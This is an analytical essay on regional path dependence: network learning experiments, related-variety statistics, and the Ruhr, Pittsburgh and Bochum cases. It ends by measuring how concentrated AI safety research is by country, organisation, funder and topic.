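| Researcher | Works on | Belief in new treatment at start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
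|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | Old | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | New | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | New | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If all four share their results, every belief falls below one half, so nobody works on the new treatment again and no new evidence can change their minds. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D had not heard about C's experiment, D would have continued and might have discovered the error. A group can therefore abandon the better method without the groupthink that Porter worried about, even when nobody is stubborn or reasons badly.

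Zollman simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher sees only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took much longer. The differences were modest, with success rates among six-person networks ranging from roughly 80 to 90 percent.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) replied that the ring's advantage depends on how hard the problem is. Zollman's old treatment succeeded 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. A difference that small would need about a million trials to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If the new treatment succeeded 52.5 percent of the time, 1,600 trials would be enough.

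Rosenstock and colleagues found that when ten researchers each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage in accuracy was below two percentage points if the better treatment succeeded 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. The advantage also mattered less in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right in 100 percent of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12 percent, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected group needed 20.

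The ring therefore helps when groups are small, each round brings little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to scarce evidence by sharing less of it. They would rather have researchers keep testing both methods, or require a field to collect more data before dropping one. They also discuss a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which people sometimes try the method they think is worse. If people do this often enough in this model, well-connected groups do better than rings.

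This reply limits Zollman's result but doesn't refute it. A carmaker gets sales figures every month, so it shouldn't need isolation to notice that a rival is selling more. A field that gets one informative result every few years is closer to Zollman's conditions, even if it has many members.

### Drilling for oil and mixing potions

The first large experiment on people contradicted Lazer and Friedman. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. In the game Wildcat Wells, players had 15 rounds to search a hidden map for the most valuable place to drill. After each round, they saw where three neighbours had drilled and how much those neighbours had earned. Mason and Watts used eight networks, in which information took an average of 2.2 to 3.9 steps to travel between two players. Groups in which information travelled faster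 earned more, even on complex maps.

The evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of games. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of the games. Counting each game separately, they found that chance alone would produce a relationship that strong about 1 time in 100. When they averaged the games on each network, leaving only eight data points, the figure rose to about 8 in 100. Every player also had three neighbours, so Mason and Watts never tested a group in which everyone could see everyone else.

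Players also copied less than Lazer and Friedman had assumed. According to He and colleagues, players drilled close to a neighbour's previous spot in only 54 percent of moves and were still ten map units apart on average in the last round. *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance*, a simulation study, finds that imperfect copying delays agreement, especially when everyone can see everyone else. Mason and Watts's players may therefore have benefited from fast news while still searching in different places.

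Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd got the opposite result in 2016 with a different task. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* describes how their players mixed six basic ingredients into more powerful ones. Discoveries followed two separate lines, and players could make the most powerful product only by combining the last ingredients of both. *Collective minds* reports that some six-member groups worked as a single team, in which everyone saw everyone's mixtures, and others as three pairs that exchanged members twice during the game. Only groups divided into pairs completed both lines and combined them.

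In a fully connected group, one player's early success draws the others onto the same line, and nobody finishes the other line. The pairs had structural holes between them, so different pairs could follow different lines, and players who moved between pairs carried discoveries with them. Denmark's first wind turbine makers combined separately developed skills in a similar way. But Derex and Boyd designed a task that rewards separation. If one line had been enough to reach the best product, the fully connected group might well have won.

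Slower communication also helped groups in a data science competition, a task closer to professional work. In every trial reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), the groups with less efficient networks found better solutions.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. Separation helps when a good early answer distracts people from a better one, or when they must develop two ideas before combining them. It mostly wastes time when any improvement leads towards the best answer.

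In simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that whether faster or slower networks did better also depended on whom people copied. Slower networks did better when everyone copied their most successful contact, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but faster networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. People who wait for several others to agree search on their own for longer, so the fast spread of solutions does less harm.

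Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, distinguish copying an answer from asking for help with one's own. In their simulation, 16 people have different skills, so each can see improvements that others miss. A fully connected group did worse than a line of people who knew only their immediate neighbours when everyone only copied, but better when they only asked each other what they would try next. Copying raised the average result but lowered the best one, and the best result in groups that only copied was worse than when everyone worked alone.

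Akçakır and colleagues present this as resolving the conflict between Lazer and Friedman's results and Mason and Watts's. It fits Mason and Watts's results poorly, because players of Wildcat Wells saw only locations and earnings and couldn't ask for advice. Imperfect copying seems to explain those results better. The distinction is still useful for real clusters, where an engineer can show a neighbour a problem without adopting the neighbour's product.

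*Facts and Figuring* (2014) studied facts and theories separately. Groups of 16 shared clues to predict the who, what, where and when of a terrorist attack. In tightly clustered networks, people gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. A close-knit district could likewise be well informed about its market but have only one interpretation of it.

He and his colleagues also had groups of 16 AI agents, all running the same language model, play Wildcat Wells. Without instructions about where to start, the agents chose the centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, and the shape of the network made no detectable difference. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised their average earnings by 9.4 points out of a possible 100, more than three times the gap between the best and worst networks. With random starts, faster networks did somewhat better on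 both hard and easy maps.

Members of a cluster may begin with similar assumptions if they trained together or came from the same parent firm, as many of Akron's tyre makers did. That would resemble starting everyone at the centre of a map, and loosening the links between them would achieve little, because even people who never spoke would search in the same place.

### Minutes and decades

The groups in these experiments usually play for minutes, and people behave differently with practice. Mason, Suri and Watts (2014), in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, looked back at 571 online experiments run over two years, including games of Wildcat Wells. Some people had played more than 100 games. In Wildcat Wells, experienced players cooperated more in the early rounds and became selfish more abruptly near the end. Those who kept returning may have been unusual from the start, but how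 beginners behave still seems a poor guide to how colleagues who have known each other for 20 years behave.

A player also learns the exact value of a drilling site at once and can abandon it without penalty. Steel managers may wait years to find out whether a slump is permanent, and by then they have built furnaces and made promises to unions. The games leave out functional and political lock-in, so leaving a shared answer may be harder in real clusters than in the games. On the other hand, over decades people retire and newcomers arrive with other ideas, which no 15-round game includes.

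The best place to drill also stays the same throughout a game of Wildcat Wells. The game can therefore show whether a group settles too early, but not whether it can change its mind after settling on an answer that was good at the time, as coal was in the Ruhr for about a century. In March's model the right answer can change, and a group in complete agreement could not adapt unless people with other beliefs joined.

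## How regions left an old path: statistics and cases

A region can recover without any of its old firms changing, as long as new industries grow alongside them. Geographers use the term "path creation" for the rise of an industry that is new to a region. Since 2007 they have searched employment records from hundreds of regions for the conditions that favour it, and much of their work examines how closely new industries resemble the ones already there.

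### Two kinds of variety

A region with many industries may benefit because its firms can pick up ideas from other trades and because it loses fewer jobs when one trade fails. Frenken, van Oort and Verburg (2007), in *Related variety, unrelated variety and regional economic growth*, argued that these benefits come from different kinds of variety. A pump maker can learn more from a compressor maker than from a bakery, so the exchange of ideas needs related variety, meaning different industries that share skills or knowledge. But pump and compressor makers may also lose their customers in the same slump, so protection against slumps needs unrelated variety, a mix of industries with little in common.

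Frenken and colleagues measured both kinds with entropy, a mathematical index of how evenly something is spread. Official statistics sort narrow industries into broad classes. If P_g is the share of a region's jobs in broad class *g*, and pᵢ is the share in narrow industry *i*, then

unrelated variety = Σ_g P_g · log₂(1/P_g)

related variety = Σ_g P_g · H_g, where H_g = Σᵢ (pᵢ/P_g) · log₂(P_g/pᵢ)

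and the sum in H_g covers the narrow industries within class *g*. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out where a randomly chosen worker has a job. Unrelated variety counts the questions that identify the broad class, and related variety counts the further questions that identify the industry within it.

Two hypothetical regions each have eight industries of equal size. Region A has four that make metal goods and four that make food. Region B has one industry in each of eight broad classes.

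| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | 8 | 8 |
| Broad classes | 2 | 8 |
| Unrelated variety | log₂ 2 = 1 | log₂ 8 = 3 |
| Related variety | log₂ 4 = 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

If demand for all metal goods collapses, Region A may lose half its jobs and Region B only an eighth. If only one kind of metal product goes out of use, both regions lose an eighth of their jobs, but workers in Region A can look for jobs in three other industries that need similar skills.

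Frenken and colleagues applied the measures to 40 Dutch regions between 1996 and 2002. After controlling for investment, research spending and population density, they found that job growth was on average 0.64 standard deviations higher in regions with one standard deviation more related variety. The relationship held in all seven versions of the analysis.

The result for unemployment was weaker. Unemployment grew more slowly in regions with more unrelated variety in only three of the five versions of the analysis, and the relationship almost disappeared when the period ended in 2001 instead of 2002. In most versions of a third analysis, productivity grew more slowly in regions with more related variety.

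Later studies disagree about how widely the Dutch result for jobs applies. *Related variety and economic development* (Content and Frenken) reviews 21 studies and finds that most support it, though some suggest that it applies only to knowledge-intensive industries. *Related Variety and Regional Development* (Bathelt and Storper, 2023) reviews the 30 most-cited studies and counts about as many with insignificant or negative effects on regional growth as with positive ones. It also reports that American metropolitan areas with more related variety in 2010 gained more jobs by 2017, but that increases in an area's related variety were not associated with increases in its jobs. Few areas changed much in those seven years, so the second test had little change to measure.

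City size may explain part of the pattern. In the United States, both kinds of variety rise strongly with population, because bigger cities have room for more kinds of industry. Frenken and colleagues controlled for population density, but Bathelt and Storper find that density is a poor substitute for size.

The index also depends on how statisticians classify industries. Coal mines, steelworks, power stations and machinery makers belong to separate broad classes, so the old Ruhr would score as having unrelated variety, even though these industries sold to each other and declined together. Bathelt and Storper point out that a region with one broad class, divided equally among ten narrow industries, has a related variety of log₂ 10, or about 3.3, and that a region with ten such classes has the same score. The index alone therefore can't distinguish a district with a single cluster from a highly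 diverse economy.

### Which industries arrive and which leave

Another way to measure relatedness is to infer it from which activities occur together. De Wettinck, De Bruyne and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development*, give the usual formulas, which they apply to countries' exports. The proximity of two products is

φ_pq = (places that specialise in both *p* and *q*) / (places that specialise in the more common of the two)

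The relatedness density of a new product *p* in place *c* is the share of *p*'s total proximity that comes from products in which the place already specialises:

ω_cp = Σ_q M_cq · φ_pq / Σ_q φ_pq

where M_cq is 1 if place *c* specialises in product *q* and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 20 regions specialise in mining machinery, 15 specialise in gearboxes for wind turbines, and 12 regions do both. The proximity between the two industries is 12/20, or 0.6. Suppose gearboxes also have a proximity of 0.3 to steel castings, 0.1 to baked goods and zero to everything else. A region that makes mining machinery and castings then has a relatedness density of 0.9 for gearboxes, and a region that has only bakeries has a density of 0.1. The measure is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing why industries occur together, but this also means that two industries may appear related merely because both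 need a port.

*How do regions diversify over time?* (Neffke, Henning and Boschma, 2011) used records of individual factories to follow manufacturing in 70 Swedish regions from 1969 to 2002. It treated industries as related if the same factories often made the products of both. Industries related to a region's existing ones were more likely to enter it, and unrelated industries were more likely to leave. Industries came and went, but each region's mix stayed about as closely related as before. In the Linköping region the mix became more closely related over 30 years, because closely related industries arrived and loosely related ones disappeared.

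Essletzbichler (2015), in *Relatedness, Industrial Branching and Technological Cohesion in US Metropolitan Areas*, found a similar pattern in 360 American metropolitan areas, using a different measure. Two industries counted as closely related if their trade with each other put them in the top tenth of all pairs. For each of 362 manufacturing industries, Essletzbichler counted the closely related industries in each city and checked whether the industry entered or left the city over the next five years. An industry with fewer than five closely related industries in its city had a 22.7 percent chance of leaving, compared with 7.7 percent for one with 30 or more. Entry was nearly five times as likely with 30 or more closely related industries as with fewer than five.

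Much of this difference comes from size, since large cities have more industries of every kind and large industries are present in more cities. Before Essletzbichler allowed for size, each additional related industry raised the odds of entry by 3.7 percent, enough to triple them over 30 such industries. Relatedness still mattered after the adjustment, but each additional related industry raised the odds by only 1.4 percent, or by about half over 30. In a further version that also counted the related industries a city lacked, the odds roughly doubled.

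Relatedness probably matters most for products that need many different skills. In the simplest case of the model in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025), output depends on every necessary input, and more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If a region has each input at 90 percent of the ideal level, a product that needs two inputs reaches 81 percent of its potential output (0.9²), while one that needs ten reaches only 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Related industries help by building up some of the missing inputs beforehand. The model implies that relatedness matters more for complex products and less in economies that already have most inputs. Hidalgo and Stojkoski find both patterns in international trade and in employment in American and Brazilian cities.

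These studies describe what usually happens, but they don't rule out unusual changes, and some of the most important changes were unusual. Bathelt and Storper note that natural-resource processing, branch factories, refining and a port dominated the Bay Area's economy before semiconductors. In the 1950s and 1960s, Dallas, Phoenix, Los Angeles and New Jersey all had large concentrations of chip design and manufacture, but they later fell behind the Bay Area. A planner using relatedness densities would have had little reason to choose the Bay Area.

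### Cities with no related industry left

A region can branch into related work only if some related work still exists. Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *How an Economy Shrinks in Space*, tracked 494 industries in 448 Japanese cities from 2009 to 2021, as the country's population fell. All 494 still existed somewhere in Japan in 2021, but the smallest cities had lost about a fifth of their industries. Whenever an industry left a city, they checked whether the city still had another in the same broad class. For example, a town that loses its hospital might still have a clinic.

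| City population | Departures that left no related industry behind |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | 26% |
| 30,000–100,000 | 20% |
| 100,000–300,000 | 9% |
| 300,000–1 million | 3% |
| Over 1 million | 1% |

When an industry disappears from a large city, its workers can usually move to a similar one, but in a small city they have no similar industry to move to in one case out of four, often because there never was one. In 2009, a quarter of the most specialised fifth of industries in cities of 10,000 to 30,000 people already had no related industry in the same city.

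The losses also tend to last. In each ten-year period since the 1980s, 71 to 80 percent of the industries a city lost were still missing at the next census. New industries arrived, but in the smallest cities they replaced only about two thirds of the jobs the departing industries had provided.

Ogawa and Mori attribute these departures to market size. Each industry needs a minimum population, and small cities are just above the minimum for many everyday services, so they can lose several at once when a modest number of residents leave. Such a town isn't locked in, because its people may understand the problem perfectly and have no better option. Ogawa and Mori argue that employment subsidies can't bring back an industry that has too few customers. This mechanism doesn't explain why a steelworks closes, since a steelworks sells far beyond its own town, but it may well affect the town's shops,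 schools and clinics afterwards if enough people leave.

### When a new industry extends the old path

Frenken and colleagues recommend that governments support related variety, because it builds on what a region can already do. But if regions mostly add industries that resemble their old ones, the statistics on relatedness are also evidence of path dependence. A coal region that takes up mining machinery, then coal chemistry, then more efficient coal-fired power stations has diversified three times, but all three still depend on coal. In a passage that Bathelt and Storper cite, Martin and Sunley warn that relatedness may help regions find new paths but "may equally encourage structural lock-in".

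In *Agents of structural change*, Neffke, Hartog and colleagues (2014) distinguish a change in a region's list of industries from a change in its underlying capabilities, meaning the skills, suppliers and institutions that firms there can draw on. A region of web designers that takes up computer games has a new industry but few new capabilities. They used records of every worker in Sweden from 1994 to 2010 to study who brought in the work least related to what a region already did.

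Existing workplaces seldom moved a region off its old path. As they grew, shrank or changed their products, they tended to make the region more specialised. New workplaces changed it more, especially those whose founders came from outside the region. Independent entrepreneurs started the most unrelated work, but their businesses survived less often where few related industries existed. New branches of established firms did not have this disadvantage, so over time they accounted for more of the lasting change.

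This agrees with the history of Polaroid and DEC, whose managers had new technology but held it back to protect an older product. It also suggests that if a government asks its largest employers how to diversify, they will mostly propose projects in their existing industries. The Ruhr's technology programmes of the 1970s and 1980s, for example, put most of their money into mining, energy and steel.

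Small related steps can still take a region a long way. In the American cities Essletzbichler studied, nearly four in ten of the manufacturing industries present in 1997 had not been there in 1975, though each city's industries remained, on average, about as closely related as before. Coventry went from sewing machines to bicycles to cars. Whether such a step ends lock-in or only postpones it depends largely on whether the customers change. Bicycle makers needed the sewing machine makers' skills but sold to different people, so a slump in sewing machines didn't ruin them. A firm that moves from pit props to coal-cutting machines still depends on coal mines and will lose its customers if they close.

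Most statistical measures combine shared skills with shared markets, so they can't separate these cases. Essletzbichler's measure is an extreme example because it defines industries as related when they trade with each other. Coal mining and steelmaking would count as highly related, although their dependence on each other was part of the Ruhr's problem.

Castaldi, Frenken and Los (2015), in *Related Variety, Unrelated Variety and Technological Breakthroughs*, studied patents in American states from 1977 to 1999 and linked unrelated variety with breakthroughs, which often combine technologies for the first time. But a region can't count on a breakthrough, and most laid-off workers need jobs before one might happen. Related branching may only delay lock-in, but a 20-year delay would still help workers because it covers about half a career.

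### The Ruhr's environmental technology

In the 1980s, firms in the Ruhr began to make a business of cleaning up the pollution from coal and steel. They made filters for chimneys, treated waste water and decontaminated soil. The region had many people with the knowledge this work needed, of furnaces, pumps, chemistry and the ground under old mines. Martin would call much of this recombination.

The initiative came partly from the old companies and their suppliers, but the demand came largely from government. A federal regulation of 1983 required large power stations to cut their sulphur emissions, so electricity companies had to buy cleaning equipment. The rebuilding of the Emscher river system later brought more public contracts. Polluted air and skilled engineers had been present in the region for decades, so they alone can't explain why the industry grew when it did.

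The first customers were often coal-fired power stations, so the new industry still depended on the old one in its early years. A firm that sold only chimney filters for coal plants would eventually lose its market as coal declined. Firms that learned to clean water or soil could sell to towns and chemical companies, in Germany and abroad, and had a better chance of outlasting coal.

This took a quarter of a century, from the first short shifts in the mines to the regulation of 1983. Some textile makers in Westmünsterland moved into technical fabrics with much less resistance.

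Employment in the new industry is hard to measure because official statistics have no class for environmental technology. Statisticians count a filter maker under machinery and a soil-cleaning firm under waste or construction. Estimates therefore depend on who draws up the list, and a broad list includes refuse collectors and waterworks staff who had their jobs before anyone used the term.

The Ruhr still lost about 322,000 industrial jobs between 1970 and 1990, even after counting any jobs that firms added by making filters and pumps. Environmental technology gave some engineers and suppliers new work, but it employed far fewer people than coal and steel had. Universities, hospitals, shops and offices did more for employment than any industry that grew out of the old ones.

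### Pittsburgh's suppliers without the mills

Pittsburgh was the centre of American steelmaking for about a century. Most of its mills closed in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and U.S. Steel shut its Homestead works in 1986. Many of the mills' suppliers stayed in business. The economist Carey Durkin Treado described these firms in *Pittsburgh's Evolving Steel Legacy and the Steel Technology Cluster* (2010). They design furnaces and rolling mills, make rolls and heat-resistant linings, write control software and advise steelmakers, and they sell to customers around the world.

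Nobody planned this. The supply firms' owners and managers kept their companies going by selling to other steelmakers, including foreign ones and the American "minimills", which melt scrap in electric furnaces and are mostly in other parts of the country. The firms didn't need a new trade because people elsewhere still wanted steel.

The Ruhr's suppliers worked for the same kind of industry and had much more trouble. Grabher's account suggests this was because they had no designers or salesmen of their own. A supplier that owns its designs and knows how to sell them can survive the loss of its biggest customer. The contrast isn't perfect, because the Ruhr also had large engineering companies that exported steel plants, and the firms in trouble were mainly small and medium-sized.

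Pittsburgh's supply firms show that functional lock-in need not last when a local industry collapses. They are weaker evidence that a region can change course, because they still depend on steel. They escaped the decline of steelmaking in Pittsburgh, and their income now comes from many countries instead of a few mills along one river, which is an improvement. But a worldwide slump in steel investment would hurt nearly all of them at once. In Frenken and colleagues' terms, they kept much of the region's related variety but added little unrelated variety.

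They also kept far fewer jobs than the mills had provided. Designing a rolling mill takes engineers and some skilled machinists, while running one used to take thousands of workers. Pittsburgh's later job growth came mostly from hospitals, universities and business services, and more recently from software and robotics, which Carnegie Mellon University had researched for decades. Many steelworkers and their children had left by then. The metropolitan area still had fewer people in 2020 than in 1980, so its fairly low unemployment in recent years partly reflects their departure.

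### Bochum's cybersecurity firms

Bochum, in the middle of the Ruhr, lost its last coal mine in the early 1970s and its Opel car factory in December 2014. It is now one of Germany's main centres of computer security research. Coal, steel and car assembly did very little to prepare it for this, so it is the clearest of the three cases of a path that began outside the old industries.

It began with the city's university, which the state had founded in the 1960s for other reasons. In the early 2000s Horst Görtz, a security software entrepreneur, endowed an IT security institute at the university. Researchers came from elsewhere to work there, and state and federal research programmes paid for much of the expansion. In 2019 the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes, opened one for security and privacy in the city.

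Firms followed the research. People from the university founded Escrypt, which protects car electronics from tampering, in 2004. A subsidiary of Bosch, the car-parts and engineering company based near Stuttgart, bought it in 2012. VMRay, which analyses malicious software, started in 2013. The city already had one company in the field, the antivirus maker G Data, founded in 1985.

Escrypt's history resembles what Neffke and colleagues found in Sweden. Independent founders began work that was new to the region, and a large firm from elsewhere then gave them money and customers. Escrypt's product was related to the German car industry, but not to the work Opel's assembly workers had done in Bochum. A count of related industries within the city would have missed this connection because the customers were in Stuttgart, Munich and Wolfsburg.

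The first of these spin-offs came about 40 years after the university's first lectures. Nobody was thinking of cybersecurity when the university opened, so the state could not have planned them. The state had created a place where people could start something that the coal and steel companies would never have thought of. For a long time, the main benefit was graduates, many of whom worked elsewhere.

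Opel employed about 20,000 people in Bochum at its height and still had more than 3,000 when the factory closed. The security firms and institutes employ only a small fraction of the peak number, and most of their jobs require a degree. Part of the old factory site now houses research institutes, technology companies and a large parcel centre that offers work to people without one.

### Inside, outside and the jobs that did not return

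Pittsburgh's steel suppliers renewed themselves using skills they already had and customers from outside. Local firms also built most of the Ruhr's environmental technology industry, but they needed a federal regulation to create the market. In Bochum, change came mainly from public money, a private donor and researchers from elsewhere, and the old companies played almost no part.

These cases don't show that outside help works better, because writers chose them for their growth. Many other towns have built technology parks that stayed half empty. The Swedish figures suggest that an unrelated start-up is less likely to survive than a related one. Bochum also had a large university for nearly four decades before the new firms appeared, which few towns of its size can match.

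Renewal from inside a region tends to be quicker, because the workers, machines and reputations already exist, and it preserves more of what people know. But the firms best placed to branch out often have the most to lose from a change of course, and they can make change harder for others. The Ruhr's large companies, for example, kept newcomers off their land and later diversified mostly in other regions.

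None of the three new industries employed as many people as the old one had. In the Ruhr, unemployment was still well above the German average in 2000, and the service jobs that had replaced most of the industrial ones usually paid less. Pittsburgh ended up with lower unemployment but also fewer people.

The people who lost their jobs also seldom got the new ones. A rolling-mill mechanic could move to a firm that designed rolling mills, and some miners could help clean up the land above their old mines, but hardly any of these workers could become cryptographers. For a 45-year-old miner in Bochum in 1970, whether another employer could get a site nearby that year mattered much more than whether the city would be known for computer security in 2020.

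## How concentrated AI safety research is

A hub is a place with a large share of a research field's people, organisations or funders. Comparing AI safety research with the Ruhr or Detroit assumes that it has a dominant hub, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Counts of articles, staff, grants and co-authors only partly support this assumption, and they disagree mainly because they are based on different definitions of AI safety research.

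### Countries and cities

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which uses a machine learning model to identify AI safety articles in a very large academic database. ETO defines the subject as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This would include studies of whether software for reading X-rays still works in a different hospital and whether a chatbot might deceive its developers.

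| Country | Share of AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of highly cited ones |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% |
| China | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% |

An article counts for a country if at least one of its authors works for an organisation there. Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, has the most articles of any university, with 646. Stanford and Berkeley, the Bay Area's two main universities, together have at most 857, or about 1.5 percent of the roughly 56,000 articles. Bay Area companies such as Meta (124 articles) and Nvidia (83) would add little, so by this definition the field has no dominant hub.

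The American share of 21 percent is uncertain, partly because some articles lack information about where their authors work. If 30 percent of articles lacked it, the American share of the rest would be 30 percent. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier edition covering 2018 to 2023, gave the United States 30 percent of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. The later edition has only 11,829 American articles, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and shows American output growing, so much of the apparent fall must come from changes in the data or the model. Both editions also leave out articles published only in Chinese.

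Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), listed organisations that exist to work on AI safety, along with the safety teams of AI companies and some university groups. He estimated that they employ the equivalent of about 600 full-time people on technical research and 500 on other work, such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 estimates.

McAleese doesn't give locations, but the head offices of the largest technical groups are well known.

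| Organisation | Technical staff (full-time equivalent) | Head office |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | London |
| Anthropic | 40 | San Francisco |
| METR | 31 | Berkeley |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | London |
| Apart Research | 30 | No single base |
| Goodfire | 29 | San Francisco |
| MATS | 20 | Berkeley |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | Stanford |
| Apollo Research | 19 | London |
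| Constellation | 18 | Berkeley |

These ten groups have 287 of the 604 technical staff on McAleese's list. If everyone worked at their group's head office, 55 percent of the 287 would be in the Bay Area and 34 percent in London. These percentages are rough, because Google DeepMind also has many staff in California and the table leaves out more than half of the people on the list.

The list has gaps. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups. It also omits academics who work on safety without using the label. Some of the non-technical figures are probably too high. A member of a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

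There is no reliable count of AI safety researchers by city. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an online essay, says most of the talent is in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, but gives no figures. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says many of the organisations it serves operate in the Bay Area, Washington and London. CSET's *AI Hubs in the United States* puts 27 percent of American AI professionals in San Francisco and 13 percent in New York, but it is an older report and covers all kinds of AI jobs.

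Concentration in AI safety research is hard to measure partly because it is hard to decide whom to count. In the spring of 2026 a contractor tried to map the whole field for MATS, a fellowship programme that trains AI safety researchers. According to the contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the same people held senior positions at several organisations, often because they had funded those organisations. Other organisations spent only part of their time on AI safety. One incubator for young researchers devoted an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its effort to AI risk and the rest to subjects such as climate and global health.

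The organisations devoted to AI safety therefore seem to have two main hubs, the Bay Area and London, with a policy centre in Washington. The two hubs are closely connected. MATS (2026) based its autumn fellows mainly in Berkeley and London, and the British government's AI Security Institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire there (*Announcing our San Francisco office*). The essay on hubs says researchers in Britain and the Bay Area have distinct priorities and that this improves debate, though it offers no evidence. If people often move between the hubs, they may carry new ideas across, but over time they may also make the hubs more alike.

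The United States also predominates in research on bias in AI, a neighbouring field. *Whose fairness?* (2026), which covers papers from 52 countries, finds that 48.7 percent have a first author in the United States. The mix of topics also varies by country, although the association is only weak to moderate. Where researchers work may therefore have some bearing on what they study, but it wouldn't predict their topics well.

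### Organisations

A 2026 study counted the AI safety papers among all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract. Its definition of safety was narrower than ETO's, with separate classes for work on fairness and on ordinary reliability. In 2019, 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3 percent) were about safety. In 2026, 999 of 11,979 (8.3 percent) were, not counting NeurIPS, whose papers for that year were not yet available.

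Most of this growth came from outside the organisations on lists like McAleese's. The study searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found at least one in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The number of papers with no such connection rose from 4 to 804.

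The count of 150 connected papers is a minimum, because the search covered only organisations on the list and probably missed about a tenth of their affiliations. Including those would raise the share from 16 to about 17 percent. The undercount could be larger if the list left out important organisations, but connected papers would be a majority in 2026 only if the search had missed more than 300 of them.

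No single organisation led more than a small fraction of the work. Of about 2,300 papers over the eight years, MATS was the main organisation behind 48, the Montreal research institute Mila behind 46, and Google DeepMind behind 42. MATS's figure is generous, because the study credited a fellowship programme even when a paper only thanked it. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, more than any other company but less than 5 percent of the total. OpenAI had at least one author on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

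Job advertisements show a similar spread. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses safety and security jobs at 540 organisations, listed on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Anthropic posted 253, the most of any AI company and 7 percent of the total. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215. Many of the AI companies' jobs were in information security rather than research, and organisations often fill posts without advertising them on the board.

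Citations are much more concentrated than papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The universities published 795 of them and the companies 383. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The comparison divides credit for joint papers among institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets half the paper and half its citations.

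Strauss and colleagues chose the eleven institutions because they were already prominent, so their study can't show what share of the whole field's citations goes to three companies. A company's paper may also attract citations because it introduces a widely used model or method, whatever other researchers think of its view of safety. Still, a newcomer who read the field's most cited work would probably read many papers from these companies. Two of the three are headquartered in San Francisco, so the Bay Area may have more influence on the field than its share of papers suggests.

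### Funders

Philanthropic funding is the most concentrated part of the field. In the study of conference papers, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, a large American grant maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund was the next most credited philanthropic funder, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute had 8.

But 120 papers are only about 5 percent of all the safety papers, and a fifth of the roughly 600 with a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. Universities, governments and companies paid for most of the others. A researcher at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, for example, is paid a salary and has no grant to acknowledge.

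The number of acknowledgements is also a poor measure of how much money funders give. A paper counts once whether the grant paid for a month of computing or a whole laboratory. Some grants reach researchers through intermediaries, and these researchers might thank only the intermediary. The notes on the MATS mapping project mention the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, handles expenses for 26 research groups and pays some researchers' living costs. An organisation that writes reports or runs training courses can also depend entirely on one funder without publishing a conference paper.

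Independent non-profit organisations probably depend most on Open Philanthropy, because they have neither a university's budget nor a company's revenue. They are also the organisations that cluster in the Bay Area and London. Their position may resemble that of a Ruhr supplier with one large customer, even though most people who publish on AI safety have never had a grant from Open Philanthropy.

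### Topics

The classification of conference papers also sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, followed by alignment training, the attempt to give models the intended aims and behaviour.

One way to measure how concentrated these papers are is to square each topic's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the result:

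effective number of topics = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

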